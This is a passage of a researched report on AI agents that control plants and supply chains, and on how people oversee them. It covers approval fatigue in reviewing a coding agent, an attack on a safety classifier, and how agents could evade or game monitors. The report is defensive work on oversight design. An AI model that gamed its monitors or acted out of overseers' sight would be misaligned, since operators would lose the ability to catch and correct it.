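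Undercounting can't explain all the losses. Opus counted about as many goods in transit as Sol but lost more than twice as much, mainly because all four of its firms held too much stock. With only four models, the link between undercounting and losses is suggestive at best. Joo and colleagues propose testing it directly by showing each agent a single figure that combines its stock, backlog and goods in transit.

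The warning also went to firms that had no need to act on it. Under the alarm standards described earlier, each recipient should have a defined response. Only the importer had a useful response, and even its best one was small.

### From the game to a real firm

In normal weather, every firm had a bullwhip ratio below 1 with all four of these models, whereas MANGO Arena and the experiments by Jiang and colleagues found large swings. Better models may partly explain the difference, but the tests also differed in other ways. Agents in the typhoon test saw their goods in transit in every prompt and were told to minimise the cost of the whole chain. Agents in MANGO Arena received a score for their own company, and those in the study by Jiang and colleagues tried to reduce their own costs. Nobody has changed these conditions one at a time with the same model.

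Results from GPT-4o mini or a model as small as Qwen-3 4B are therefore weak evidence of how much current models' decisions will swing. The more lasting findings are that a chain can magnify small differences between decisions and that a good average can hide bad runs. The typhoon test is better evidence about recent models, though it used low reasoning effort and a single wording of the instructions. It also sampled each decision only once, so it can't separate the models' inconsistency from the effect of demand.

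The game also leaves out most of a real supply chain, and none of these experiments ran in a real company. The game has one product and one supplier per firm, and in most versions the factory can make any amount. Real firms can cancel orders or phone a supplier to ask whether a large one is a mistake. They may also face longer delays and compete with many other firms for the same goods, which could make the swings worse.

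For a firm that already orders by formula, the right comparison is a formula, not student teams. In the typhoon test, a simple formula had lower costs than every model in normal weather, and in MANGO Arena, a rule with no forecasting was far steadier. But a rule that copies the customer's order never rebuilds stock after a loss, and a formula can't use a news report about a storm.

A firm could have a language model turn the written warning into a probability and let a formula set the order size. This would keep the model in the slower supervisory role that Du and Chan recommend. The experiments haven't tested this arrangement, but the best formula in the typhoon study needed only the probability to make a small gain from the warning.

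## Reinforcement-learning agents at the Fadhili gas plant

Several agents that learned by trial and error now directly control acid gas removal at the Fadhili Gas Plant in Saudi Arabia, which belongs to the Saudi energy company Aramco. The Japanese control-systems company Yokogawa (2025) announced on 29 October 2025 that it had commissioned them. The two companies have reported savings but published almost nothing about how the agents work together.

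### Removing acid gas

Natural gas often comes out of the ground mixed with carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous and corrosive. Both form acids in water, so engineers call them acid gas. The usual way to remove them is to send the gas up a column while a solution of *amines*, compounds that bind acid gas, flows down it. The loaded solution then goes to a second column, where heat from steam drives off the acid gas. A pump returns the hot solution to the first column, and on the way it usually warms the loaded solution heading to the second. The unit combines a recycle with heat integration, the two features that help oscillations spread through a chemical plant.

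The main controls are the flow of amine and the flow of steam, and they interact. If each unit of amine arrives carrying 0.05 units of acid gas and leaves carrying 0.45, it picks up 0.40, so the pump has to circulate 250 units of amine to remove 100 units of acid gas. With less steam, the amine might arrive still carrying 0.10 and pick up only 0.35, so the pump would have to circulate 286 units. Total steam use would then fall only if steam per unit of amine fell by more than 12.5%. If one agent managed the steam and another the pump, the steam agent could reduce steam per unit of amine while the plant's energy use went up.

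Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* adds that the composition of the incoming gas varies and that temperature effects make these units hard to control.

### How FKDPP learns

The agents use Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. In reinforcement learning, the score after each action is called a *reward* and the rule for choosing actions is called a *policy*.

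Dynamic policy programming, the core of the method, keeps a preference Ψ(s, a) for each action a in each state s of the plant. After trying an action, it updates the preference:

new Ψ(s, a) = Ψ(s, a) − M(s) + r + γ·M(s′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the state that follows, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. M is the average preference in a state, weighted towards the actions with higher preferences. The preference for an action rises if its reward and the state it leads to are together better than the average for the starting state. Because the old preference carries over, one lucky trial doesn't reverse the policy.

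The *kernel* part uses preferences from similar states to estimate those in a state the program has not encountered. The *factorial* part splits up the choice of action. Ten valves with five possible moves each have almost ten million combinations but only 50 separate moves. However, scoring each valve separately misses cases where opening one valve is good only if another closes.

*Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) tested a close variant on a commercial simulator of a plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of glues and paints. The variant learned a stable policy and increased production without being given the simulator's equations. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (Zhu, Takami and colleagues, 2022) reported steady improvement on the same process even with badly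 chosen learning settings. Both results come from simulation, and the second paper has a Yokogawa co-author.

Trade-offs are much easier to express in a reward than strict limits. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes hard constraints as a major remaining challenge in process control. Suppose a move saves steam worth 2 points but has a 1% chance of breaking a limit, which carries a 100-point penalty. The expected penalty is 1 point, so the program makes the move. With a larger penalty, the program would reject more of these moves but not necessarily all of them, which is why plants keep their safety functions outside the learned policy.

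### The trial at ENEOS Materials

Yokogawa has disclosed far more about an earlier site, a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that JSR owned until 2022 and ENEOS Materials owns now. A distillation column there separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Waste heat from other processes supplies part of the column's heat, but the supply varies, and rain or snow can quickly upset the column. Neither PID loops nor more advanced control methods could control two of the valves, so operators set them by hand around the clock.

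Engineers first built a simulator from the plant's design data. According to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article by a Yokogawa vice president, the algorithm needed only about 30 learning trials on it. The engineers then compared the policy with live data and with past operating data, including what it would have done when problems occurred. According to Yokogawa (2022), they also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with the policy's instructions. For a time, operators typed the policy's valve positions into the control system themselves, before the policy got direct control with the plant's existing interlocks in place and a plan for what to do if the AI malfunctioned.

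This work took 18 months, from August 2020 to February 2022, for two valves. *Smart control, real impact* (2025), by Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues at Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, gives seven to eight months as the typical time to introduce conventional advanced control, and treats this as a drawback. The ENEOS project was the first of its kind and later ones should go faster, but the number of learning trials is a poor guide to how long a project takes.

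The policy ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, when a scheduled shutdown ended the trial. The companies had set 30 days as the minimum for success. All the product met its specifications. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant staff member recalls that several operators phoned during the trial to ask if they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

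The policy went back into service after the shutdown, and ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that liquid levels stayed stable as outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and that steam use was 40% lower than under manual control. The policy now keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the plant's staff hope to reach 2%.

Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says the same control model could stay in use after the plant was modified during the shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. But the later customer story describes a new version, adjusted by Yokogawa, that went into use in April 2022. Both can be true if the old model would still have worked. Donepudi and colleagues describe the algorithm as constantly learning, although their diagram shows engineers training a model first and then installing it. The ENEOS record fits a policy that stays fixed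 until engineers replace it, which is easier to check than one that keeps learning on the live plant.

The ENEOS record is good evidence that a learned policy can run a difficult piece of equipment for a long time. It provides no evidence about how several agents would interact, because a single policy moves both valves, much as one MPC program can replace two separate controllers.

The plant's staff were not worried about failures because they could "simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation", meaning the plant's ordinary distributed control system. On this column, normal operation meant a skilled person adjusting two valves by hand. The company's production-technology director cites the retirement of experienced staff as a reason for wanting AI control. Unless operators keep practising, manual control will become a less reliable fallback the longer the AI runs well.

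### Savings without a baseline

At Fadhili, Yokogawa again trained and evaluated the agents on a simulator of the plant. It then introduced them in three phases, each covering more of the unit, until they controlled the core of the process. It connected them to its CENTUM VP control system so that the plant's existing safety functions would still apply.

The announcement reports these initial results:

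| Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|
| Amine and steam use | 10% to 15% lower |
| Power use | About 5% lower |
| Process stability | Improved, no figure given |
| Manual intervention by operators | Significantly lower, no figure given |

These are company statements, and Yokogawa said at the time that a detailed evaluation was still under way. It did not say how long the test lasted or what the agents replaced. "Amine use" could mean the flow through the pump or how much fresh amine the plant buys to replace losses.

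If it means the flow, much of the saving could come simply from circulating less amine. Operators can circulate more than they need as a margin against impure gas. Cutting that flow by 10% to 15% would cut the steam needed to heat it by roughly the same share and save some pumping power. A lower fixed setpoint might then have achieved part of the saving without AI, although the agents may be able to run closer to the limit when conditions change. A comparison with a well-tuned conventional controller would show how much the agents add, but neither company has published one.

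More than a year later, the results of the detailed evaluation do not seem to have appeared. Waters's *Yokogawa showcases AI-enabled autonomous technologies at ADIPEC*, which summarizes the company's exhibits at the November 2026 trade show, contains no new figures from Fadhili. MEED's *Industrial AI drives a new era of value realisation* (2026) describes Aramco's agents in general as acting within guardrails with a human in the loop, which could mean anything from an operator approving each move to an operator only monitoring the system.

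On 19 November, Yokogawa began selling CENTUM R7.02, a version of its control system with AI control built in (Yokogawa, 2026). Donepudi and colleagues had described a separate computer that exchanged data with the control system. In R7.02 the policy runs inside the controller, according to *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) from Le Fil IA, a French news site written by AI agents. This should shorten the loop delay and makes it much easier for a plant to add a second and a third AI controller on connected equipment.

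### What is known about coordination

Yokogawa calls the Fadhili agents "coordinated" but doesn't explain what that means. It has not disclosed how many there are, which valves or setpoints each one controls, how often they act, or whether an arbiter can reject their moves. It also hasn't said whether they share one reward. That is probably the most useful missing detail, because in the supply-chain experiments, the whole chain performed worse with agents that had each learned to cut their own firm's costs than with untrained agents.

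The agents were introduced in phases, so those in the first phase may have trained before the later ones existed. If so, their environment changed when the later agents started running. Retraining all the agents together after each phase would deal with this, and Yokogawa may have done so.

Neither company has described what happens when an operator switches off one agent and leaves the rest running. On the Wood and Berry column, switching off the steam loop doubles the effective gain of the reflux controller. An engineer can compensate by lowering a PID controller's gain, but a learned policy usually has no single setting to adjust. Engineers could use the simulator to test every combination in which some agents are on and others are off, under the same set of disturbances. Four agents, for example, have only 14 such combinations.

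The existing safety functions don't answer the question either, since they would end an oscillation only by shutting equipment down.

Operators' displays at Fadhili are also undisclosed. Le Fil IA reports that in CENTUM R7.02, operators follow the AI from their usual workstation, as they would a PID loop. This spares them another screen, but the resemblance could mislead them. An operator who sees a PID loop's error can roughly predict its next move, whereas the ENEOS policy surprised people who had run the column for years. The new version shows how much each measurement contributed to a result, but Le Fil IA mentions this only for a separate function that estimates product quality. In 2022, Yokogawa listed "explainable operation" among FKDPP's benefits without describing what an operator would see.

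### Advice and checked proposals

An AI system can have much less authority than this. Yokogawa distinguishes three levels, in which the AI moves the valves, enters setpoints for ordinary controllers, or suggests setpoints to a person.

Emerson, a US competitor, chose the most cautious level for an agent it introduced in July 2026, as Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026) reports. The agent addresses the problem that engineers at Eastman had to solve by hand. It searches the history of each control loop in a power or water plant for oscillation, sluggishness and controllers stuck at a limit. It ranks the loops by severity and assesses whether the cause is the loop's tuning, a faulty sensor or something upstream. It then proposes new PID settings and the order in which to change them, which matters when loops interact. Emerson's *Meet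 the Ovation Loop Performance Monitor Agent* describes it as "advisory-only by design, with no writes to the controller".

A wrong diagnosis from this agent has no effect until an engineer accepts it. The brochure doesn't give figures on how often the diagnoses are right, but the agent records each loop's performance before and after a change, so a plant could work this out. Reviewing the recommendations takes the engineer's time. An engineer responsible for 300 loops, of which 20% need tuning as in Nash's data, would start with about 60 recommendations to review. Advice also comes too slowly for a column like the one at ENEOS, where the valves need constant adjustment.

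A design between these two uses language-model agents whose proposals must pass an automatic check before they take effect. Rosenthal's check, a 30-minute simulation, reduced the worst errors on the distillation column, but the check in the simulated chemical plant described earlier let through a series of actions based on a wrong diagnosis.

A simulated check can also miss a slow oscillation, even if the copy contains every agent. If swings grow by 10% a step, as in the two-agent example, and there is a step every five minutes, they grow by a factor of about 1.77 in 30 minutes. A check that looks 30 minutes ahead will therefore approve everything until the swings reach 56% of the limit. After that it will start to reject proposals for breaking the limit, but those rejections don't show that two agents are working against each other. Looking further ahead would give an earlier warning, but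 the forecast gets less accurate with every step.

| Design | What the AI can change | What stands between it and the plant | If someone switches it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS policy | Two valve positions | Interlocks and safety systems | Operators adjust the valves by hand |
| Fadhili agents | Acid gas removal, handles undisclosed | Existing safety functions | Undisclosed |
| Rosenthal's supervisor | Two purity setpoints | A 30-minute simulation with nine limits, then an MPC controller | The MPC controller carries on |
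| Emerson's agent | Nothing | An engineer | Nothing changes |

The designs differ more in the last column than in their savings. Rosenthal's supervisor and Emerson's agent both sit on top of controllers that can run the plant without them, so an operator who distrusts the AI can switch it off at little risk. At ENEOS, the AI took over a job that no automatic controller could do. This made it far more valuable to the plant, but operators who switch it off during a disturbance must take over their hardest task at the worst time.

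## Rules and workload limits for people supervising AI agents

Five weeks after Yokogawa announced the Fadhili agents, nine security agencies from seven countries published voluntary joint guidance for companies that use AI in plants and other critical infrastructure. CISA, the US agency responsible for protecting such infrastructure, led the work with the Australian Signals Directorate. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. *Operational technology* means the computers that monitor or move physical equipment.

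The agencies set out four principles:

- Understand AI, including its particular risks, how suppliers develop it and what staff need to learn.
- Decide whether the plant needs AI at all, or whether an established technology would do the job.
- Set up governance, with named responsibilities, audits and testing.
- Build in human oversight and safe ways for the AI to fail.

### What the guidance requires of people and plants

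CISA advises plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". Where AI changes the control logic, the plant should add points at which a person can step in, triggered, for example, by a safety threshold, a reading from a different sensor or a change in the state of the process. The agencies also say that language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions.

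Plants should set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or manual operation. Their emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI, and contracts should let the operator disable a supplier's AI features. Staff should also keep their manual skills. This would be the hardest requirement to meet at ENEOS, where manual control was the only fallback.

Testing should start on purpose-built equipment, then move to realistic systems with real hardware attached, and only then to the live plant.

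The agencies recognise that false alarms from AI add to operators' workload. They ask plants to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. In their worked example of a system that predicts generator failures, false alarms must be "rare", but they don't say how rare.

The advice is most detailed for AI that only reads data, such as that generator system. For AI that moves valves, CISA gives no figure for how quickly a person must be able to respond. It also says little about several agents on one system. It names cascading failure from "tighter coupling of actions" as a risk and asks plants to list their AI components and everything that relies on them, but it doesn't ask for a test with all the agents running or with one switched off. The list is still a good start, because plants need to know which agents they have before they can coordinate them.

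### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, avoid trusting it too readily, overrule it and stop it.

These duties do not apply yet. A July 2026 amendment, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the technical standards before the duties begin.

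Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An agent that only reduces a plant's steam use may not count as a safety component, so Article 14 may not apply to many always-on optimizing agents.

The article has no rule for groups of agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that a draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, will have to define effective oversight for cases where one agent delegates to another and nobody sees the intermediate results. A draft international guide, ISO/IEC 42105, doesn't cover multi-agent systems. Even a good rule for delegation would miss some risks in a plant, because two agents can destabilize the same column without exchanging a message.

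### Tests for several agents together

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, is the most direct official treatment of systems with several agents. It warns that agents that are each safe alone may not form a safe system. It recommends assembling all the agents in a test environment, in the configuration that will go live, and letting them interact over many rounds. Testers should start with few agents and few permitted actions, then introduce faults, such as a missing agent, a delayed response or contradictory data, and check whether the system contains or amplifies them.

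CISA's guidance lacks this test. But Reid and colleagues wrote the test for language-model agents in organisations and don't claim that it fits narrower systems, such as the reinforcement-learning agents at Fadhili. They also acknowledge that the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of agents, and that testers have to repeat each run because the same starting point can lead to different results.

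Industrial tests are at an earlier stage. *ADMITBench* (2026) assesses whether a language model's advice to plant operators is acceptable, but leaves safety review to each site. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) lists coordination between agents as one of five things to validate, and gives an example in which agents help engineers set up industrial drives. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) proposes a benchmark that would use data from real open-pit mines to measure coordination as well as results. None of the three is a standard that a plant could require its suppliers to meet. In December 2026, a conference in Beijing held a forum on reliability testing for industrial agents, according to CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026).

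Commercial tools have the same gap. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) reviewed 22 tools for managing AI agents and found that none fully covered effects that arise between agents. It scored the tools against its own framework, so the result depends partly on how it defines full coverage.

### How people review an agent's requests

The best data on human review come from programming. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 93% of requests according to an earlier figure quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

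A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. They also gave the same commands to an automatic classifier:

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands caught, of 1,053 | Share |
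|---|---|---|
| Human tester | 143 | 13.6% |
| Automatic classifier | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either of them | 943 | 89.6% |

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were a poor backup for the classifier, catching about 15% of the dangerous commands that it also caught but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that it missed. The last row of the table follows from the published counts.

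These testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so an operator who knows the plant may well do better. Anthropic also sells the classifier and doesn't report in its announcement how many safe commands the classifier blocks. The company still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in,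 but the study doesn't show how many problems they overlooked.

Better displays have been of limited help to supervisors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) presents a new interface for checking the work of agents that operate a computer. Users found errors faster, but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. They also felt more confident, which is a disadvantage for a supervisor whose accuracy has not improved.

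None of these experiments involved plant operators or agents that share equipment.

### Whether more checkpoints make a system safer

*The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It* (Panigrahi, 2026) argues that when a factory adds checkpoints to raise low catch rates, each one beyond a certain number makes it less safe, because operators begin to approve by reflex. The article contains no experiment, and Panigrahi co-founded a company that sells software to manufacturers.

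Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect with 125 actions by a coding agent. An automatic guard scored each action for risk and passed the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught everything up to a set number of reviews, and then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%:

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
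|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything to the reviewer was worse in all three cases. Turan states that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, so it shows that the objection is coherent, not that real reviewers behave this way. The Anthropic experiment supports the curve's decline but not its starting point, because even fresh testers missed most of the dangerous commands.

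The usual solution is to ask people for decisions less often and about more important things. Panigrahi proposes three zones, in which the agent goes ahead with routine actions, pauses for a quick confirmation in moderately unusual cases, and waits for a full review when the risk is high. The people who run the process would set the boundaries, since they know the consequences of a missed problem or a needless stop. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has similarly argued to the US government that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person.

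Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of Claude Code's individual requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. People apparently think about the plans, although many of those rejections may reflect a preference for a different approach rather than concern about danger.

The zones have a serious weakness when agents interact. Every correction in the two-agent loop at the start was small, routine and reasonable, so all of them would fall in the first zone while the swings grew. To catch this, a plant would have to assign zones by the combined effect of all recent changes to the shared equipment, and none of these proposals includes this.

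One person cannot approve every change when many agents are running. If forty agents each propose one change every five minutes, 80 proposals arrive in ten minutes. Reviewing them would take about 35 minutes at 26 seconds each, the slowest pace in the experiment with pipeline and refinery operators.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum review load for each person. When a reviewer's load exceeds that limit, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Slowing down works for office tasks, but in a closed loop it lengthens the delay and can make stable agents unstable. A proposal that waits too long should therefore expire, and the agent should calculate a new one from fresh data.

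They also suggest slipping known errors into the review queue to measure how many the reviewers catch, as Anthropic did in its experiment. In a plant, the software would have to keep these fake proposals from reaching the equipment even if a reviewer approves them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking whether reviewers disagree with an agent less often over time. It also recommends rotating reviewers and choosing people who don't benefit from an approval.

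### An alert budget for forty agents

Monitoring agents creates alerts as well as approvals. Suppose software checks each of forty agents once a minute and wrongly reports a problem in 1% of checks. The expected number of false alerts in ten minutes is

40 agents × 10 checks × 0.01 = 4

The usual target is about one alarm every ten minutes per operator, from all sources combined. The monitor alone produces 576 false alerts a day, which is four times that rate. If the errors are independent, they will also cluster by chance into an alarm flood about once every two or three days.

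Now suppose a data link used by all forty agents fails. Forty alerts with the same cause arrive within a minute, and an operator who spends 26 seconds on each needs about 17 minutes to deal with them.

A plant can make the monitor less sensitive, group the alerts, or do both. In this example, the agents work on eight pieces of equipment, five agents to each. The monitor can send one alert for each piece of equipment, and it can also wait until at least two of the five agents look wrong in the same minute:

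| Monitoring design | False alerts in ten minutes | Alerts when the shared link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent separately, 1% false-alarm rate | 4.0 | 40 |
| Each agent separately, 0.1% | 0.4 | 40 |
| One alert per piece of equipment, 1% | 3.9 | 8 |
| One alert per piece of equipment, 0.1% | 0.4 | 8 |
| One alert when two of five agents look wrong, 1% | 0.08 | 8 |

Grouping reduces the flood to eight alerts but hardly reduces the false ones, because isolated errors rarely occur on the same equipment in the same minute. Lowering the false-alarm rate cuts the false alerts but leaves the flood as large as before, so a plant needs both. An alert for the data link itself would reduce the eight alerts to one.

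The two-agent rule deals with both problems, but it can miss a fault that affects only one agent. It also depends on the monitor's errors being independent. If all five agents on a column use the same noisy sensor, they can appear faulty at the same time when nothing has happened.

A lower false-alarm rate also makes the monitor slower to detect faults. If its readings follow a normal distribution and a fault shifts them by three standard deviations, one check detects the fault about 75% of the time at a 1% false-alarm rate and about 46% of the time at 0.1%. After five checks, the chances of detection rise to 99.9% and 96%, so the stricter setting suits faults that develop over several minutes but not a cascade like Spain's.

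CISA asks for a comparison of false alarms with real faults. If one real fault occurs each day, the first design produces 576 false alerts per real fault, the 0.1% setting about 58, and the two-agent rule about 11. Even at 11, an operator would learn to expect a false alert, and these alerts add to the plant's ordinary alarms. Most of the monitor's results should therefore go into a log, and only those with a defined response should become alarms.

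### Signals from shared equipment

A monitor that checks each agent separately can't detect the two-agent instability at any sensitivity, because neither agent does anything wrong. Someone also has to monitor the variables that the agents share. The evidence for the main proposals is uneven:

| Proposal | What people have tested | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Detect regular swings in a shared variable | Worked on recordings from chemical plants | That it works when agents learn or change strategy |
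| Detect agents that undo each other's changes | CloudWeaver caught conflicting requests in a short cloud trial | That an alert about it helps an operator |
| Count rejected proposals | AURA logged its rejections | That the count gives a useful warning |
| Put the monitor out of the agents' reach | A separate classifier caught most dangerous coding commands | That a similar monitor works in a plant |
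| Switch agents off in a rehearsed order | Control theory and simulations show that partial shutdowns can be unstable | That rehearsal prevents this with AI agents |

The simplest signal is the number of times a shared setting reverses direction, but this count can rank harmless jitter above a dangerous swing. Over ten changes, a setting that moves up or down at random reverses between four and five times on average, while an oscillation with a period of six steps, like that of the two agents at their stability limit, reverses only about three times. A better signal would exclude small changes and measure whether the reversals come at regular intervals, as the index from the Eastman case does, and how the size of each swing compares with the one before.

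A monitor can detect agents with conflicting goals by their opposing actions, such as one agent deleting a server and another recreating it. But the two agents in the unstable loop pushed in the same direction, so a monitor that checked only for opposing actions would have missed them. The monitor should also add up the agents' corrections and compare the total with the error. In the unstable loop, the agents' first corrections totaled 12 against an error of 10, so the excess was detectable before any oscillation developed.

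Collecting rejected proposals takes little extra work where an arbiter is already in place. Since a single deadlock can cause hundreds of rejections, as it did with AURA, an alert should identify the rule that keeps blocking the agents and the settings involved. A low count is only weak evidence of stability, because an arbiter that checks each proposal separately can approve every step of a growing oscillation.

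Records for individual agents are still necessary, because a swing in a shared variable doesn't show which agent caused it. CISA recommends logging an AI system's decisions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. With such a log, an operator who gets one alert about a column could see which agents changed its settings in the last hour.

### Monitors that agents cannot alter

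A monitor is little use if the agents can change its settings or its data. CISA prefers designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI, and the AI has no permanent connection back in. A monitor can follow the same principle by receiving its own copy of the measurements. Only people should be able to change its limits, through the plant's normal review. It should also have some sensors that the agents don't use, because a wrong signal, like the valve position at Milford Haven, could otherwise mislead both the agents and the monitor.

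Agents can also undermine a monitor without tampering with it. If engineers reward an agent for a good monitoring score, training will favour any behaviour that the monitor fails to detect, harmful or not. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend keeping those scores out of the agents' training.

Using the same language model for the agents and the monitor is also risky. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A simple calculation, such as the total of all corrections, isn't prone to the same errors as a language model, and engineers can verify it.

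A separate monitor can still be unreliable. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic cases, the classifier missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These were deliberate attacks on a coding tool, so the figures don't predict how often a plant's monitor would miss an oscillation.

### A rehearsed order for switching agents off

Besides good warnings, operators need a safe way to respond. Reid and colleagues recommend that switching off a supervising agent also switch off every agent it has started, since these could otherwise keep acting unnoticed. They also suggest a time limit after which an agent stops by itself. Both measures suit office software, but in a plant, an agent that stops without warning opens its loop and can destabilize the others.

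Nobody can test every partial shutdown in advance, because forty agents have about a trillion combinations of on and off. If operators always switch the agents off in the same order, only 39 partial combinations can occur. If they also switch off all five agents on a piece of equipment together, only seven can occur. Engineers can test that many on a simulator, each under several disturbances.

Switching agents off in the reverse of the order in which they were installed is a sensible first choice, because each step returns the plant to a combination of agents that has already run on the real equipment. This advantage disappears if engineers have since retrained the remaining agents or changed the plant, so the order needs retesting after every such change.

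Operators also have to finish the sequence before the safety system acts. If each of the eight groups takes a minute to switch off and the swings grow by 10% a minute, the swings will more than double before the last group is off. Operators may need a second sequence that starts with the equipment where the swing is largest, and a limit beyond which they stop the process itself. CISA asks plants to write down how to bypass an AI system but doesn't mention the order of the steps. A timed drill on the simulator would show whether operators can finish in time.
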